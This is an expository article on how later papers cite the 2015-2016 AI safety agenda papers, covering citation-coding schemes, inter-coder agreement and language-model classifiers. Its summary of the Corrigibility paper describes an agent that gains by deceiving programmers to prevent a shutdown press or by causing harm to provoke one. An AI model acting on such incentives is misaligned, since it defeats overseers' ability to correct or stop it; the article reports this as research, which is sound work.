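# Ceremonial and substantive citation of the AI safety agenda papers of 2015 and 2016

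## The agenda papers of 2015 and 2016 and what a citation to them can mean

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm that their designers never intended. In 2015 and 2016 a small number of them published agenda papers, which mainly list problems for other people to work on. Some later authors cite these papers because they use a definition or method from them. Others need a reference for the claim that AI safety is a serious topic, and many other papers would do equally well.

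The difference is easiest to see in two passages that cite the same work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) listed five problems about accidents in machine learning, including how to make a system behave well when its inputs differ from its training data. A month later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) took up nearly the same problem. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to separate Soviet tanks from American ones but was actually separating sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They want a classifier that detects such a gap in its training data and requests human input. They then compare their definition with the earlier one. They write that the technical challenge is the same, but that Amodei and colleagues treat "scalable oversight" (supervising a system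 when human feedback is expensive) as a separate problem, while they include part of it under their own heading. This comparison would be false if the citation pointed to another safety paper.

The other passage comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes training agents on a learned model of what their users want. Its authors write that they build on "taxonomies and problem definitions from many authors before us" and cite more than eight works in a row, with *Concrete Problems* somewhere in the middle. The sentence doesn't show which definition came from which work, and any one of the references could be removed without loss. The authors may well rely on *Concrete Problems* elsewhere, but the judgement concerns only this citing passage, meaning the sentence or sentences that contain the reference, read in context.

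The tank passage contains a substantive citation, meaning that the citing authors rely on specific content of the cited work, such as a definition, method, result or argument, even if only to dispute it. The string of references is ceremonial. One could remove a ceremonial citation, or cite another paper on the same theme instead, without changing the citing paper's question, method or conclusions. In a name-only citation, the citing authors credit an agenda paper for a term but study a problem with a different definition. This is a separate class because the agenda paper did supply the term, and readers who recognise it will tend to assume that the problem came from the same paper. An example would be a paper that credited Amodei and colleagues for "reward hacking" and then measured something their text does not describe. Borrowing a label does not by itself make a citation name-only. Taylor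 and colleagues take the label "inductive ambiguity identification" from an agenda of 2014, but they also take the problem it refers to.

Even the substantive example is weak evidence that one paper grew out of the other. The two appeared only about five weeks apart, and the label Taylor and colleagues use is older than both. They also report that some of their topics were inspired by conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. They would quite possibly have worked on the tank problem even if *Concrete Problems* had never appeared.

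### The five papers

The group consists of five works, whose dates don't fit neatly into 2015 and 2016. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote *Corrigibility* (2015) for a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which had announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014). *Corrigibility* treats one problem at length and is an agenda paper only in a loose sense. But it is one of six supporting papers for a larger agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", which MIRI announced in December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014).

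That larger agenda is now known as Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI retitled it in July 2016, ahead of its 2017 publication in a Springer anthology, to help distinguish it from a second agenda then in preparation. MIRI announced the second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, on 27 July in *New paper* (2016).

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) had a more public start. People at a 2015 conference on the future of AI contributed to the draft, and it accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same title, which more than 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. The Oxford Martin School lists a version by Dewey (2015) under the date 23 January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published the article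 on 31 December 2015. *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, was a joint project of researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Google's publications page lists it as a preprint.

| Work | Public since | Problems it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* | October 2014 | How to build a system that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown |
| Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations* | December 2014 | Realistic world-models; decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner); error tolerance; value specification |
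| Russell and colleagues, *Research Priorities* | January 2015 | Short term: economic effects; law and ethics; verification, validity, security and control. Long term: the same last four, for very capable systems |
| Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems* | June 2016 | Negative side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight; safe exploration; distributional shift |
| Taylor and colleagues, *Advanced Machine Learning Systems* | July 2016 | Inductive ambiguity identification; robust human imitation; informed oversight; generalizable environmental goals; conservative concepts; impact measures; mild optimization; averting instrumental incentives |

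### What a later author can take from each

The five papers differ a good deal in which definitions and methods they contain, and an author can hardly cite a paper for one it lacks.

*Research Priorities* contains the least that a later paper could adopt. Russell and colleagues give examples of worthwhile research and stress that the examples are not exhaustive. A typical entry, such as the one on forecasting which jobs machines will take, consists of a few questions and pointers to other people's work, and the reference list has more than 80 items. The closest thing to a set of definitions is the division of robustness research into verification, validity, security and control, three of which come with a one-line question ("Did I build the right system?" for validity). Someone who wants a technique for verifying a learning system will follow a reference and cite the paper it leads to. They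 can still cite *Research Priorities* for the four-way division, the reading list, and the fact that Russell and colleagues called the topic important in a journal article backed by a widely signed letter. For that reason alone, one would expect most citations to it to be ceremonial.

The article also cites two of the other four works, for different purposes. Russell and colleagues credit *Corrigibility* with the term "corrigible" and with the idea that one might design a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) under which a system does not try to avoid shutdown. This citation is for specific content, although their description is narrower than the original, which also covers deceiving the programmers and building uncorrectable successors. They cite the MIRI agenda in a sentence about existing approaches that future research could extend or criticise, where another MIRI report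 would have served.

Soares and Fallenstein offer named problems, some of them under the heading "Technical problem". One is naturalized induction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment and has to guess the next. It considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. This predictor is outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI system runs on a computer inside that world. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the set of possible worlds, the preference for simple ones and the scoring rule should look like in that case. They don't answer the question, but it specifies what is missing precisely enough for a later author to adopt it as a research problem. They offer no method to adopt and refer readers to a separate report for details, so a mathematician who works on the problem may cite only that report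 and not the agenda.

*Corrigibility* is at the other end. Soares and colleagues give a formal model that anyone can reuse, with theorems about it. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores outcomes by its ordinary utility function. If somebody does, it receives a fixed amount *c* for shutting down. Now suppose that some deceptive first action lowers the chance of a press by δ and costs χ in ordinary utility. Deception pays whenever

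δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ

Here *v* is the ordinary utility that the deceptive action yields if nobody presses the button, and *p* is the chance that nobody would have pressed it anyway. If *c* is low enough, the agent gains by preventing the press. Similarly, if *c* is high enough, the agent gains by provoking a press, possibly through deliberate harm. In this small example, setting *c* to the maximum ordinary utility the agent could get without a press removes both incentives. The authors also list five conditions for a full solution and report that they know of no proposal that meets them all.

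Those conditions are easy to cite for their specific content. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) says that the field has made little progress on useful and corrigible goals since Soares and colleagues set them out. The sentence serves as motivation, which is often a sign of a ceremonial citation, but it refers to content that a general paper on AI risk could not supply.

*Concrete Problems* combines a review of earlier work with new proposals, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge. They mainly review existing work on safe exploration and distributional shift, where there was already a lot. On side effects and reward hacking, where there was less, they try to define the problem and suggest approaches. One suggestion for side effects is to penalise a robot for any change from the starting state of its surroundings, but they note that such a robot would also resist changes that other people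 make. Another is to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. They call these suggestions "preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out". A later author who uses a problem, a proposal or an objection from the paper would be citing it substantively.

OpenAI announced the paper by Amodei and colleagues in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), writing that "Many of the problems are not new" and that the contribution lay in exploring them in the context of cutting-edge systems. Olah (2016), writing for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, said the machine learning community had already thought a good deal about most of them. The paper was therefore partly a review, so what a citation to it means depends on which of its five problems it is cited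 for. A citation for safe exploration may stand in for older literature on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), in which case the ideas came from that literature. A citation for side effects is more likely to point to the source of the idea, though even here Amodei and colleagues mention an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents".

Taylor and colleagues give each of their eight topics a short introduction, a survey of related work and some directions for research. On inductive ambiguity, they survey several families of existing methods and explain where each falls short. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but they have in mind settings where even one error could be too many. A later author gets a named problem and reasons why known methods do not solve it, but no new method. In a 2016 conference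 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained in detail one approach to the problem, "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner must either answer accurately or indicate that it can't. That method already existed, so an author who uses it should mainly cite its inventors.

Taylor also distinguished the agendas in the talk by the kind of work they involve. The agent foundations problems do not depend on how a future system works. Her own agenda assumes very capable systems that broadly resemble today's machine learning, and *Concrete Problems* looks for questions that researchers can study with current methods. A researcher with a reinforcement learning agent and a few free weeks could start directly on the questions in *Concrete Problems*, so it probably has more chances of substantive citation than the others, whatever the merits of the ideas.

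### What a citation count leaves out

People who argue that one of these agendas shaped AI safety tend to offer its citation count as proof. They are claiming that later work exists, or has the form it has, because of the agenda. A citation count alone cannot establish this, because it adds substantive, ceremonial and name-only citations together. No published study seems to have sorted the citations to these five papers by use. Reading individual passages can show what each kind of citation looks like, but not how common each kind is.

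A count also depends on which version of a work the index covers. On 9 June 2026, SciSpace, a search site for scholarly papers, showed what appears to be a count of 70 citations for the book chapter by Soares and Fallenstein (2017). Authors cite this agenda in several forms. Russell and colleagues list it under its first title, Taylor and colleagues cite the 2014 report under the new title, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the year as 2017. An index that counts only citations to the chapter may miss the first two.

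A well-known paper published at the start of a field's growth will collect citations as the field expands, whether or not it contributed to the expansion. *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, charts growing numbers of publications per year since then. The review assumes that the spread of deep learning explains part of the growth. Habit may also add citations. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They did not study citations to the agendas, but authors who collaborate mostly within one field could easily come to share the same standard references.

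Citation counts can also understate an agenda's influence, because an agenda can change what people work on without being cited. When MIRI announced the agenda by Taylor and colleagues, it committed about half of its research time to that agenda. On the day *Concrete Problems* came out, OpenAI reported that some of the problems were already going into OpenAI Gym, its software for testing reinforcement learning agents. A researcher who used one of those test environments might work on one of the five problems for months and never cite the paper.

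## How a citing passage is classified, by hand and by machine

Information scientists use citation context analysis to find out what purpose a reference serves, which for an agenda paper means reading the passages in later work that cite it. In 1965 Eugene Garfield listed 15 reasons for citing a paper but did not study how often each one occurs, according to Kunnath, Herrmannova and colleagues in *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations* (2021). Early coders read all the passages themselves, but software now does much of the reading. The 41 studies that Tahamtan and Bornmann reviewed in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) include both hand-coded and automated ones.

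### From a list of papers to a label

Coders start with a list of citing papers. If an agenda paper has changed its title, they have to search under every title and date. If the list is too long to read, they draw a random sample. For *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (2018), Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues took 52 papers at random from an archive of computational linguistics and labelled 1,436 citations in them. Some kinds of citation were so rare that they added 533 passages from other papers, which they found by searching for words typical of those kinds, such as "future". The additions help to train a classifier, but they overrepresent the rare kinds, so the combined set can't show how common each kind is.

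Coders can read only the papers they can get. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained AI systems that people adapt to many tasks. They had full text only for open-access papers, so they weighted those papers to represent the rest. If 200 papers cite a model in a given year and 50 of them are open access, each of the 50 counts as four. This works as long as closed papers cite the model in much the same way as open-access ones.

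The next step is to extract every mention, because a paper may cite the same work once as background and once as the source of its method. Trišović and colleagues found 1.43 million mentions, or nearly three per paper. Software can miss mentions without warning. At one point 62% of their open-access papers seemed to have no reference data, because a fault in a public database sometimes made it return incomplete results for large requests. They noticed the problem only because they had built a second extraction system.

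Mentions without a reference are harder to recover. Kunnath and colleagues point out that authors often cite a work once and afterwards write only the name of its method or dataset. Someone could cite *Concrete Problems* in the first paragraph, build an experiment on negative side effects in the fourth section, and never repeat the reference. A coder who looked only for references would see only the first paragraph and call the citation ceremonial. It therefore makes sense to search each paper for the agenda's terms as well.

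Then the coder reads each mention with the surrounding text, because authors may praise a work in one sentence and criticise it in the next. Jurgens and colleagues mention an estimate that the text about a citation averages 1.6 sentences. Trišović and colleagues settled on three sentences of context. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, gave their coders the whole paragraph and the citing paper's abstract. The longer context suits agenda papers better, since a coder can hardly tell whether a paper relies on a problem borrowed from an agenda without knowing what the paper is about.

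Two coders label each passage independently. Jurgens and colleagues wrote their guidelines after a pilot with ten papers, held two practice rounds, had two trained coders label everything, and then settled the disagreements. Sudharsan and colleagues had two or three people label each of 394 citations and kept the 369 on which the labelers at least partly agreed. The discarded passages were presumably among the hardest, so a classifier tested on the rest has a slightly easier task than it would in practice.

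Finally, the citing paper takes the label of its strongest mention, so a paper with four ceremonial mentions and one substantive mention counts as substantive. The rule is sensible because one real use is enough to show reliance. But one ceremonial mention mislabeled as substantive is also enough to make the paper count as substantive, and this risk grows with the number of mentions.

### What the common labels miss

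Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan published the best-known early scheme in 1975, after reading 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics with 575 references. They classified each reference in four ways, by whether it supplies an idea (conceptual) or a tool (operational), whether the new work builds on the old or offers an alternative, whether the new work confirms or rejects the old, and whether the reference is organic or perfunctory. An organic reference is one the reader needs in order to follow the new paper, while a perfunctory one acknowledges that somebody else has worked in the area. Kunnath and colleagues report that 40% of the references were perfunctory.

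*Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (Murugesan and Moravcsik, 1978) reports tests of whether other people could reproduce the scheme's classifications, and applies the scheme to further specialties and journals.

Organic and perfunctory are close to substantive and ceremonial, but a citation can be both organic and ceremonial. A reader new to AI safety may well need a reference that explains the field, which makes the reference organic. But many papers could explain it, so citing an agenda paper for this purpose is ceremonial. The scheme also has no category for name-only citations, which a coder could reasonably call organic because the reader still needs to know where the term comes from.

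Jurgens and colleagues merged several later schemes into six labels. *Background* is for relevant information about the field, *motivation* for work that illustrates the need for a goal or method, *uses* for borrowed data or methods, *extension* for data or methods the citing paper builds on, *comparison or contrast* for what its name suggests, and *future* for work the citing authors may take up later. They labelled 1,021 of their 1,969 passages as background, even though they had deliberately searched for the rarer kinds.

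The labels *background*, *uses* and *extension* work well for citations of software or a dataset, but less well for citations of an agenda paper, whose main product is a list of problems. A researcher who adopts the paper's definition of a problem has not used any data and may not have used a method, so the citation can easily be labelled *background*, along with citations made only to show that the topic matters. *Motivation* has a similar weakness, because it covers both "this specific unsolved problem is the one we work on" and "many people worry about AI".

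Sudharsan and colleagues make this objection in general form. In their view, a single background label hides the difference between knowledge a reader needs to interpret the work and loosely related context. They studied papers that apply language technology to social science, and split citations into seven kinds:

| Label | What the cited work does for the citing paper | Citations |
|---|---|---|
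| Substantiation and basis | Supports a claim and supplies an idea or method that the paper builds on | 24 |
| Basis | Supplies a central idea, method or tool | 19 |
| Substantiation | Supports a specific claim | 75 |
| Use | Supplies a tool or method that the authors apply unchanged | 64 |
| Definition | Explains a term | 11 |
| Analysis | Serves as an object of comparison or criticism | 47 |
| Related work | Offers an example of work in the area | 129 |

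Two of their examples show why the split helps. A paper on disinformation websites cites an earlier work for a definition of propaganda. A paper on the fairness of depression classifiers cites another work for the remark that researchers have tried many techniques on a problem. Both would probably be background under the 2018 labels, but here the first is a definition and the second is related work.

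This scheme still needs adjusting for agenda papers. Sudharsan and colleagues rank the labels by how deeply citing authors engage with the cited work, and they put analysis at the bottom together with related work. That ranking suits their question of whether language researchers absorb ideas from other disciplines. But an author who examines the definition of corrigibility in detail in order to reject it relies heavily on its content, so for tracing an agenda the citation is substantive. Sudharsan and colleagues also treat a citation in an introduction as a sign of high engagement, but introductions are where one would look first for framing citations, which merely show that a topic matters or has recognition.

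Labels of this kind are somewhat related to what authors think of their own references. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated the importance of every reference in a paper they had written. They gave higher ratings to references cited for conceptual ideas, or to justify methods and analyses, than to those cited for general background. The location, frequency and length of a citation also predicted its importance, though less well for self-citations.

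### Two tests for an agenda paper

None of the schemes fits exactly, so asking two questions about each citing passage is easier. The first is whether another reference on the theme would serve as well. The second is whether deleting the reference and the content it supplies would change the citing paper's question, definition, method or conclusion.

| Would another reference serve? | Would deletion change the paper? | Label |
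|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Substantive |
| Yes | No | Ceremonial |
| Yes | Yes | Ceremonial: the paper needs the content, but many works supply it |
| No | No | Name-only if the authors credit a term and study a differently defined problem; otherwise ceremonial |

Coders need a copy of the agenda paper beside them because of the last row. To identify a name-only citation, they have to compare two definitions, and the citing passage usually contains at most one.

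Russell and colleagues cite the MIRI agenda as one existing approach. This citation is easy to classify as ceremonial, because they could have cited another MIRI report instead, and the article would lose only a pointer if the reference were removed.

Another example is the reference Taylor and colleagues give for "inductive ambiguity identification", a problem they took from the 2014 agenda. The citation is substantive because a general paper on AI risk would not define the problem, and without the reference and everything it supplied, one of their eight topics would lose its name and starting definition.

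The tank passage, in which Taylor and colleagues compare this problem with its counterpart in *Concrete Problems*, is much harder to classify. No other reference could replace the citation, but the second test is difficult to apply. Taylor and colleagues already had their definition from 2014, and deleting the comparison would not change their survey of methods or their suggestions for research. On that reading, the citation is ceremonial despite all its detail. But the comparison also shows where the problem ends, which is part of its definition, so deleting the passage would leave the definition a little vaguer. The second reading seems better and keeps the citation narrowly substantive, though a careful coder could decide the other way.

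Both tests concern the text and not the author's motives. After studying how citing papers used four biochemistry articles from one Amsterdam laboratory, Leydesdorff and Amsterdamska sent a questionnaire to the 239 citing authors. It asked, among other things, why they had cited the article and what role it had played in their research. From the 107 replies, Leydesdorff and Amsterdamska concluded that the authors' reasons did not correspond directly to the uses in the text. Someone may owe a research topic to an agenda paper and cite it only in passing, or discuss it at length because a reviewer asked for that. In both cases the tests would describe the paper correctly but give the wrong impression of what influenced its author.

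### How far two coders agree

If careful people can classify the tank passage differently, a study should report how often its coders disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which they agree, but it overstates how reliable the coders are when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two coders label 200 passages. Each calls 160 of them (80%) ceremonial, and they give the same label to 170 (85%). Two people who handed out labels at random, in the same proportions, would both say "ceremonial" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "substantive" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would agree on 68% of passages without reading any. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement the coders reached beyond chance with the most they could have reached:

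κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which *Beyond kappa*, an article on diagnostic agreement, defines in the same way for any two raters and two categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two coders' kappa is about halfway between these values.

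The 85% agreement in the example overstates how well the coders agree on which citations are substantive. They agree that 145 passages are ceremonial and 25 are substantive, and they split on the other 30. Each coder found 40 substantive citations, but only 25 of these are the same. If each coder listed the papers that really use an agenda, the two lists would overlap by only 63%.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the coders still agree on 85% of passages but each calls half of them ceremonial, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70. If each calls 90% ceremonial, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.17. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as a paradox, since kappa can be low when the coders agree on nearly everything. For citations the low value is informative, because in the 90% case each coder labels 20 of 200 passages substantive,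 and only five of these passages are the same for both. Most citations of most agenda papers are probably ceremonial, so a study should report kappa together with the agreement on substantive passages alone.

Real coders do about as well as the pair in the example. Sudharsan and colleagues report complete agreement on 64% of citations and a value of 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for more than two coders. They used seven labels, though, and agreement would probably be higher with only two. Measures of agreement can't detect a mistake that both coders make. If both believe that "we build on" always signals reliance, they will agree on the wrong label for the string of references in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

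### What a language model needs to see

A person has the patience to label perhaps a few hundred passages, but a program can label a million. One common way to automate the work is to train a classifier on passages that people have already labelled. Jurgens and colleagues did this with hand-designed clues, such as the section in which the citation appears, the verb tense, and phrases like "we extend". The other common way is to prompt a large language model with the passage and a list of possible labels.

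Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested what such a prompt has to contain. Abstracts and author lists are easier to collect than citing sentences, so it would help if they were enough for a model to guess a citation's purpose. They gave eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the citing sentence alone, the sentence with abstracts and author lists, the abstracts alone, or the author lists alone. The test passages came from the six-label collection by Jurgens and colleagues and a larger collection with three labels (background, method and result). They tested all four versions of the prompt on the same passages, so any difference in score came from the prompt.

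They scored the answers by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines two shares: how many of the passages that received the label deserve it, and how many of the passages that deserve it received it. Macro-F1 is the plain average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and 1 is a perfect score. One of the two strongest models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored as follows with label definitions but no worked examples:

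| Text in the prompt | Six labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sentence only | 0.617 | 0.736 |
| Citing sentence, abstracts and author lists | 0.513 | 0.749 |
| Abstracts only | 0.202 | 0.426 |
| Author lists only | 0.145 | 0.345 |

The citing sentence was indispensable for all eight models in both collections. Adding abstracts and authors made no reliable difference in most comparisons and slightly reduced performance in one. Adding definitions of the labels to a prompt with three examples raised the three-label score by 0.095 for gpt-oss-20b and by 0.028 for the only other model on which Bezerra and Amancio tried this. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering took 22 to 653 times as long as the fastest model and were no more accurate. Small classifiers trained on labelled passages scored highest, reaching 0.70 on six labels and 0.85 on three.

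Without labelled citations to the AI safety agendas, a classifier can't be trained for these papers, so prompting a language model is the obvious place to start. In a test with six labels, gpt-oss-20b correctly labelled 148 of 164 background citations, but it labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background and got only 5 of 16 extensions right. These counts pool four runs over the same 92 passages, so the 16 extensions are really only four, and the results are less reliable than they look. Still, errors of this kind would make later authors look less dependent on an agenda than they are.

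Sudharsan and colleagues had similar trouble with a larger commercial model. They had ChatGPT 5.2 apply their seven labels by answering a series of questions. It did fairly well on tools that authors had used unchanged (an F1 score of 0.75) and poorly on definitions (0.40). It missed all 24 citations that both supported a claim and supplied the basis of the work. Newer models may do better, but these errors fell on some of the citations that matter most for an agenda paper.

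A model might classify a citation of a famous paper by the paper's reputation instead of by what the passage says. Bezerra and Amancio note that authors tend to cite the same people for the same purpose. In the three-label collection, one could predict 84% of the labels for recurring author names from how other passages cited those names. The models did not seem to rely on this much, and they were no more accurate for highly cited works, but most works in the test were not famous. A model that has read thousands of papers citing *Concrete Problems* might have learned that people usually cite it as background. If it then gave every citation that label, it would miss the differences the study was meant to find. Hiding the title and the authors' names from the model would be a simple precaution.

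### Background or use in half a million papers

Trişović and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many of the papers that cite a foundation model also use it, a question close to the one about agendas. They tried several methods, including trained classifiers, whole papers as context, and a rule that counted every citation in an introduction as background. Giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini three sentences and a short prompt worked best. They marked the citation with tags and asked GPT-4.1-mini to pretend to be the author of the sentences and choose one of three answers: I only refer to the foundation model as background, I use it as it is, or I train it further for my own purposes.

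People then checked 100 randomly chosen sentences for each label. They estimated that the classifier labelled 2.8% of background sentences as use and 1.8% as retraining, for a total of 4.6%. A paper takes the label of its strongest mention, so the chance of mislabelling it grows with the number of background mentions. If the errors are independent, a paper with three background mentions has a 13% chance of being wrongly labelled as using or retraining the model, and a paper with ten has a 38% chance.

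To correct for this, Trišović and colleagues looked at papers in which exactly one sentence had been labeled as use or retraining, because a person can tell whether such a paper is a false alarm by checking that one sentence. They then used these papers to estimate the number of false alarms among the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of papers with ten mentions have exactly one such sentence, and that half of those are false alarms. These false alarms make up 10% of all ten-mention papers. With an error rate of 4.6% per sentence, about 80% of all false alarms among ten-mention papers will have exactly one wrong sentence. The total share of false alarms is therefore 10% / 0.80, or 12.5% of ten-mention papers, which is subtracted from the share that appear to be users.

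Over the past five years, the uncorrected labels would have overstated the use of foundation models by 22% and retraining by 124%. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated the number of users by 160%.

One cannot simply apply that last ratio to the AI safety agendas. A classifier would probably make more mistakes in judging whether someone adopted a problem than whether someone ran a piece of software, which is a fairly definite fact that authors have to report in their methods section. Trišović and colleagues also corrected only for false alarms, not for uses the classifier had missed. This was reasonable because papers that use a foundation model cite such models in ten sentences on average, and about three of those sentences reveal the use, so the classifier would have to miss all three to overlook it. A paper that takes a problem from an agenda may mention it only once,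 so the classifier could overlook the use by misreading one sentence.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

When a classifier makes both kinds of mistake, a simple formula can correct the total, provided that someone has measured how often each mistake occurs. Sensitivity is the share of truly substantive passages that the classifier labels substantive. Specificity is the share of the other passages that it correctly leaves out. The observed share of substantive labels then has two sources, the real ones it caught and the false alarms:

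observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. If a classifier with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.85 labels 20% of passages substantive, the corrected share is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

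A fairly good classifier can still overcount substantive passages by a factor of two. Suppose 91 of 1,000 passages are substantive. The classifier correctly labels 64 of them as substantive, but it also mislabels 15% of the other 909, or 136 passages. It therefore counts 200 passages as substantive, or 20% of the total, and more than two thirds of those are not. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which 64 were labeled correctly, so anyone who wants examples of substantive citations still has to read all 200.

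The correction can also give a negative share. This would happen if the same classifier had labelled only 10% of passages substantive, because false alarms alone should have produced more than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper make similar comments, sets negative results to zero. Its classifier was better, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 hand-labelled pairs, and its correction assumes that these error rates hold for all 65,704 pairs. The same assumption would be doubtful for citations, because Bezerra and Amancio found that their models' accuracy on the six-label collection varied from 27% to 56% depending on the section of the paper. One would have to measure the error rates on passages that cite the agenda papers, preferably separately for introductions and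 methods sections.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable with a weak classifier, one whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a small number. Even for the classifier in the example, the corrected share is uncertain. If its specificity of 0.85 comes from 100 hand-labelled ceremonial passages, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.78 and 0.92. The corrected share is zero at 0.78 and 19% at 0.92.

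For an agenda paper, it may therefore be better to estimate the substantive share by hand. To find 100 ceremonial passages for checking the classifier, someone would have to read about 110 passages chosen at random. Those 110 passages already give an estimate of the substantive share, about 9%, plus or minus about five percentage points, which is a narrower range than the corrected machine count gives. A classifier is worth using when it is much more accurate than this one, or when the aim is to find candidates for a person to read.

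## What studies of other much-cited works found

If a hand count finds that 9% of the citations to an agenda paper are substantive, whether that is low depends on what is usual for other papers. Researchers have looked for comparable figures by asking authors how much their references influenced them, and by reading all the citations to one famous work. The results seem to conflict. A survey across 15 fields found that famous papers influenced the people who cited them more than obscure papers did, but researchers who read through the citations to classics in sociology and management mostly found passing mentions.

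### Asking the citing authors

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references for *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. The team took papers published in 2000, 2005 or 2010, ranked them by citation count within each field and year, and drew five from every percentile. In early 2018 they emailed people who had cited the chosen papers in 2015, and about 15% finished the survey. Each respondent answered questions about two references from the same article, so the analysis could account for respondents who tend to rate every reference as influential.

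The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Teplitskiy and colleagues call the answer the citation's influence intensity. The five possible answers ranged from very minor to very major. A minor influence affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, and a moderate one affected an important part, such as an additional analysis. A major one affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and a very major one motivated the entire project.

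Excluding respondents' references to their own work, 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence, 17.6% had a major or very major one, and about 29% were in between. The most common answer was "minor" in every field except physical chemistry and applied physics, where it was "moderate". Because the sample covers all percentiles evenly, it gives obscure papers about as much weight as famous ones. Most citations go to better-known papers, so the overall share with a major influence is probably a little higher.

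References to more highly cited papers are more likely to reflect major influence. The survey's statistical model predicts a 6.2% chance of this for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in citations multiplies the odds by about 1.4. This implies a chance of about 12% for a paper with 100 citations, nearly twice that for a paper with one, although Teplitskiy and colleagues describe citations in this range as broadly similar in many fields.

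The ratios are more informative than the levels. Oddly, the prediction for a paper with 1,000 citations is below the overall share of 17.6%, presumably because the prediction is for a typical respondent, while a minority who often report major influence raise the overall share.

Respondents had usually found the highly cited papers earlier in their projects, more often through colleagues or talks, and knew their contents better. The citation count itself may also matter. About 15% of the survey forms showed the paper's true count. Respondents who saw a low count rated the paper's quality slightly lower than those who saw no count. Seeing a high count made little difference. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that real differences in quality matter more than the effect of seeing the count.

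The survey is limited as evidence about AI safety, partly because none of its 15 fields is computer science. The nearest are electrical engineering and telecommunications. Also, even at 10,000 citations, about four in five references had less than a major influence, so an agenda paper could have an unusually strong influence on the people who cite it and still collect mostly light citations.

### Reading the citations to one classic

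Max Weber's account of bureaucracy helped to found the study of organisations. In *From king to court jester* (2005), Lounsbury and Carberry tracked citations to him in every article that *Administrative Science Quarterly* (ASQ), a leading journal in that field, published from 1956 to 2002. They conclude that authors increasingly cited him ceremonially. Researchers had moved from studying bureaucracy in the 1950s and 1960s to studying how organisations get resources from their surroundings in the 1970s and 1980s, but about 15% of the articles in ASQ and another leading journal still cited him between 1980 and 2002. Citations to an agenda paper could likewise become more ceremonial if researchers kept citing it after moving on to other problems.

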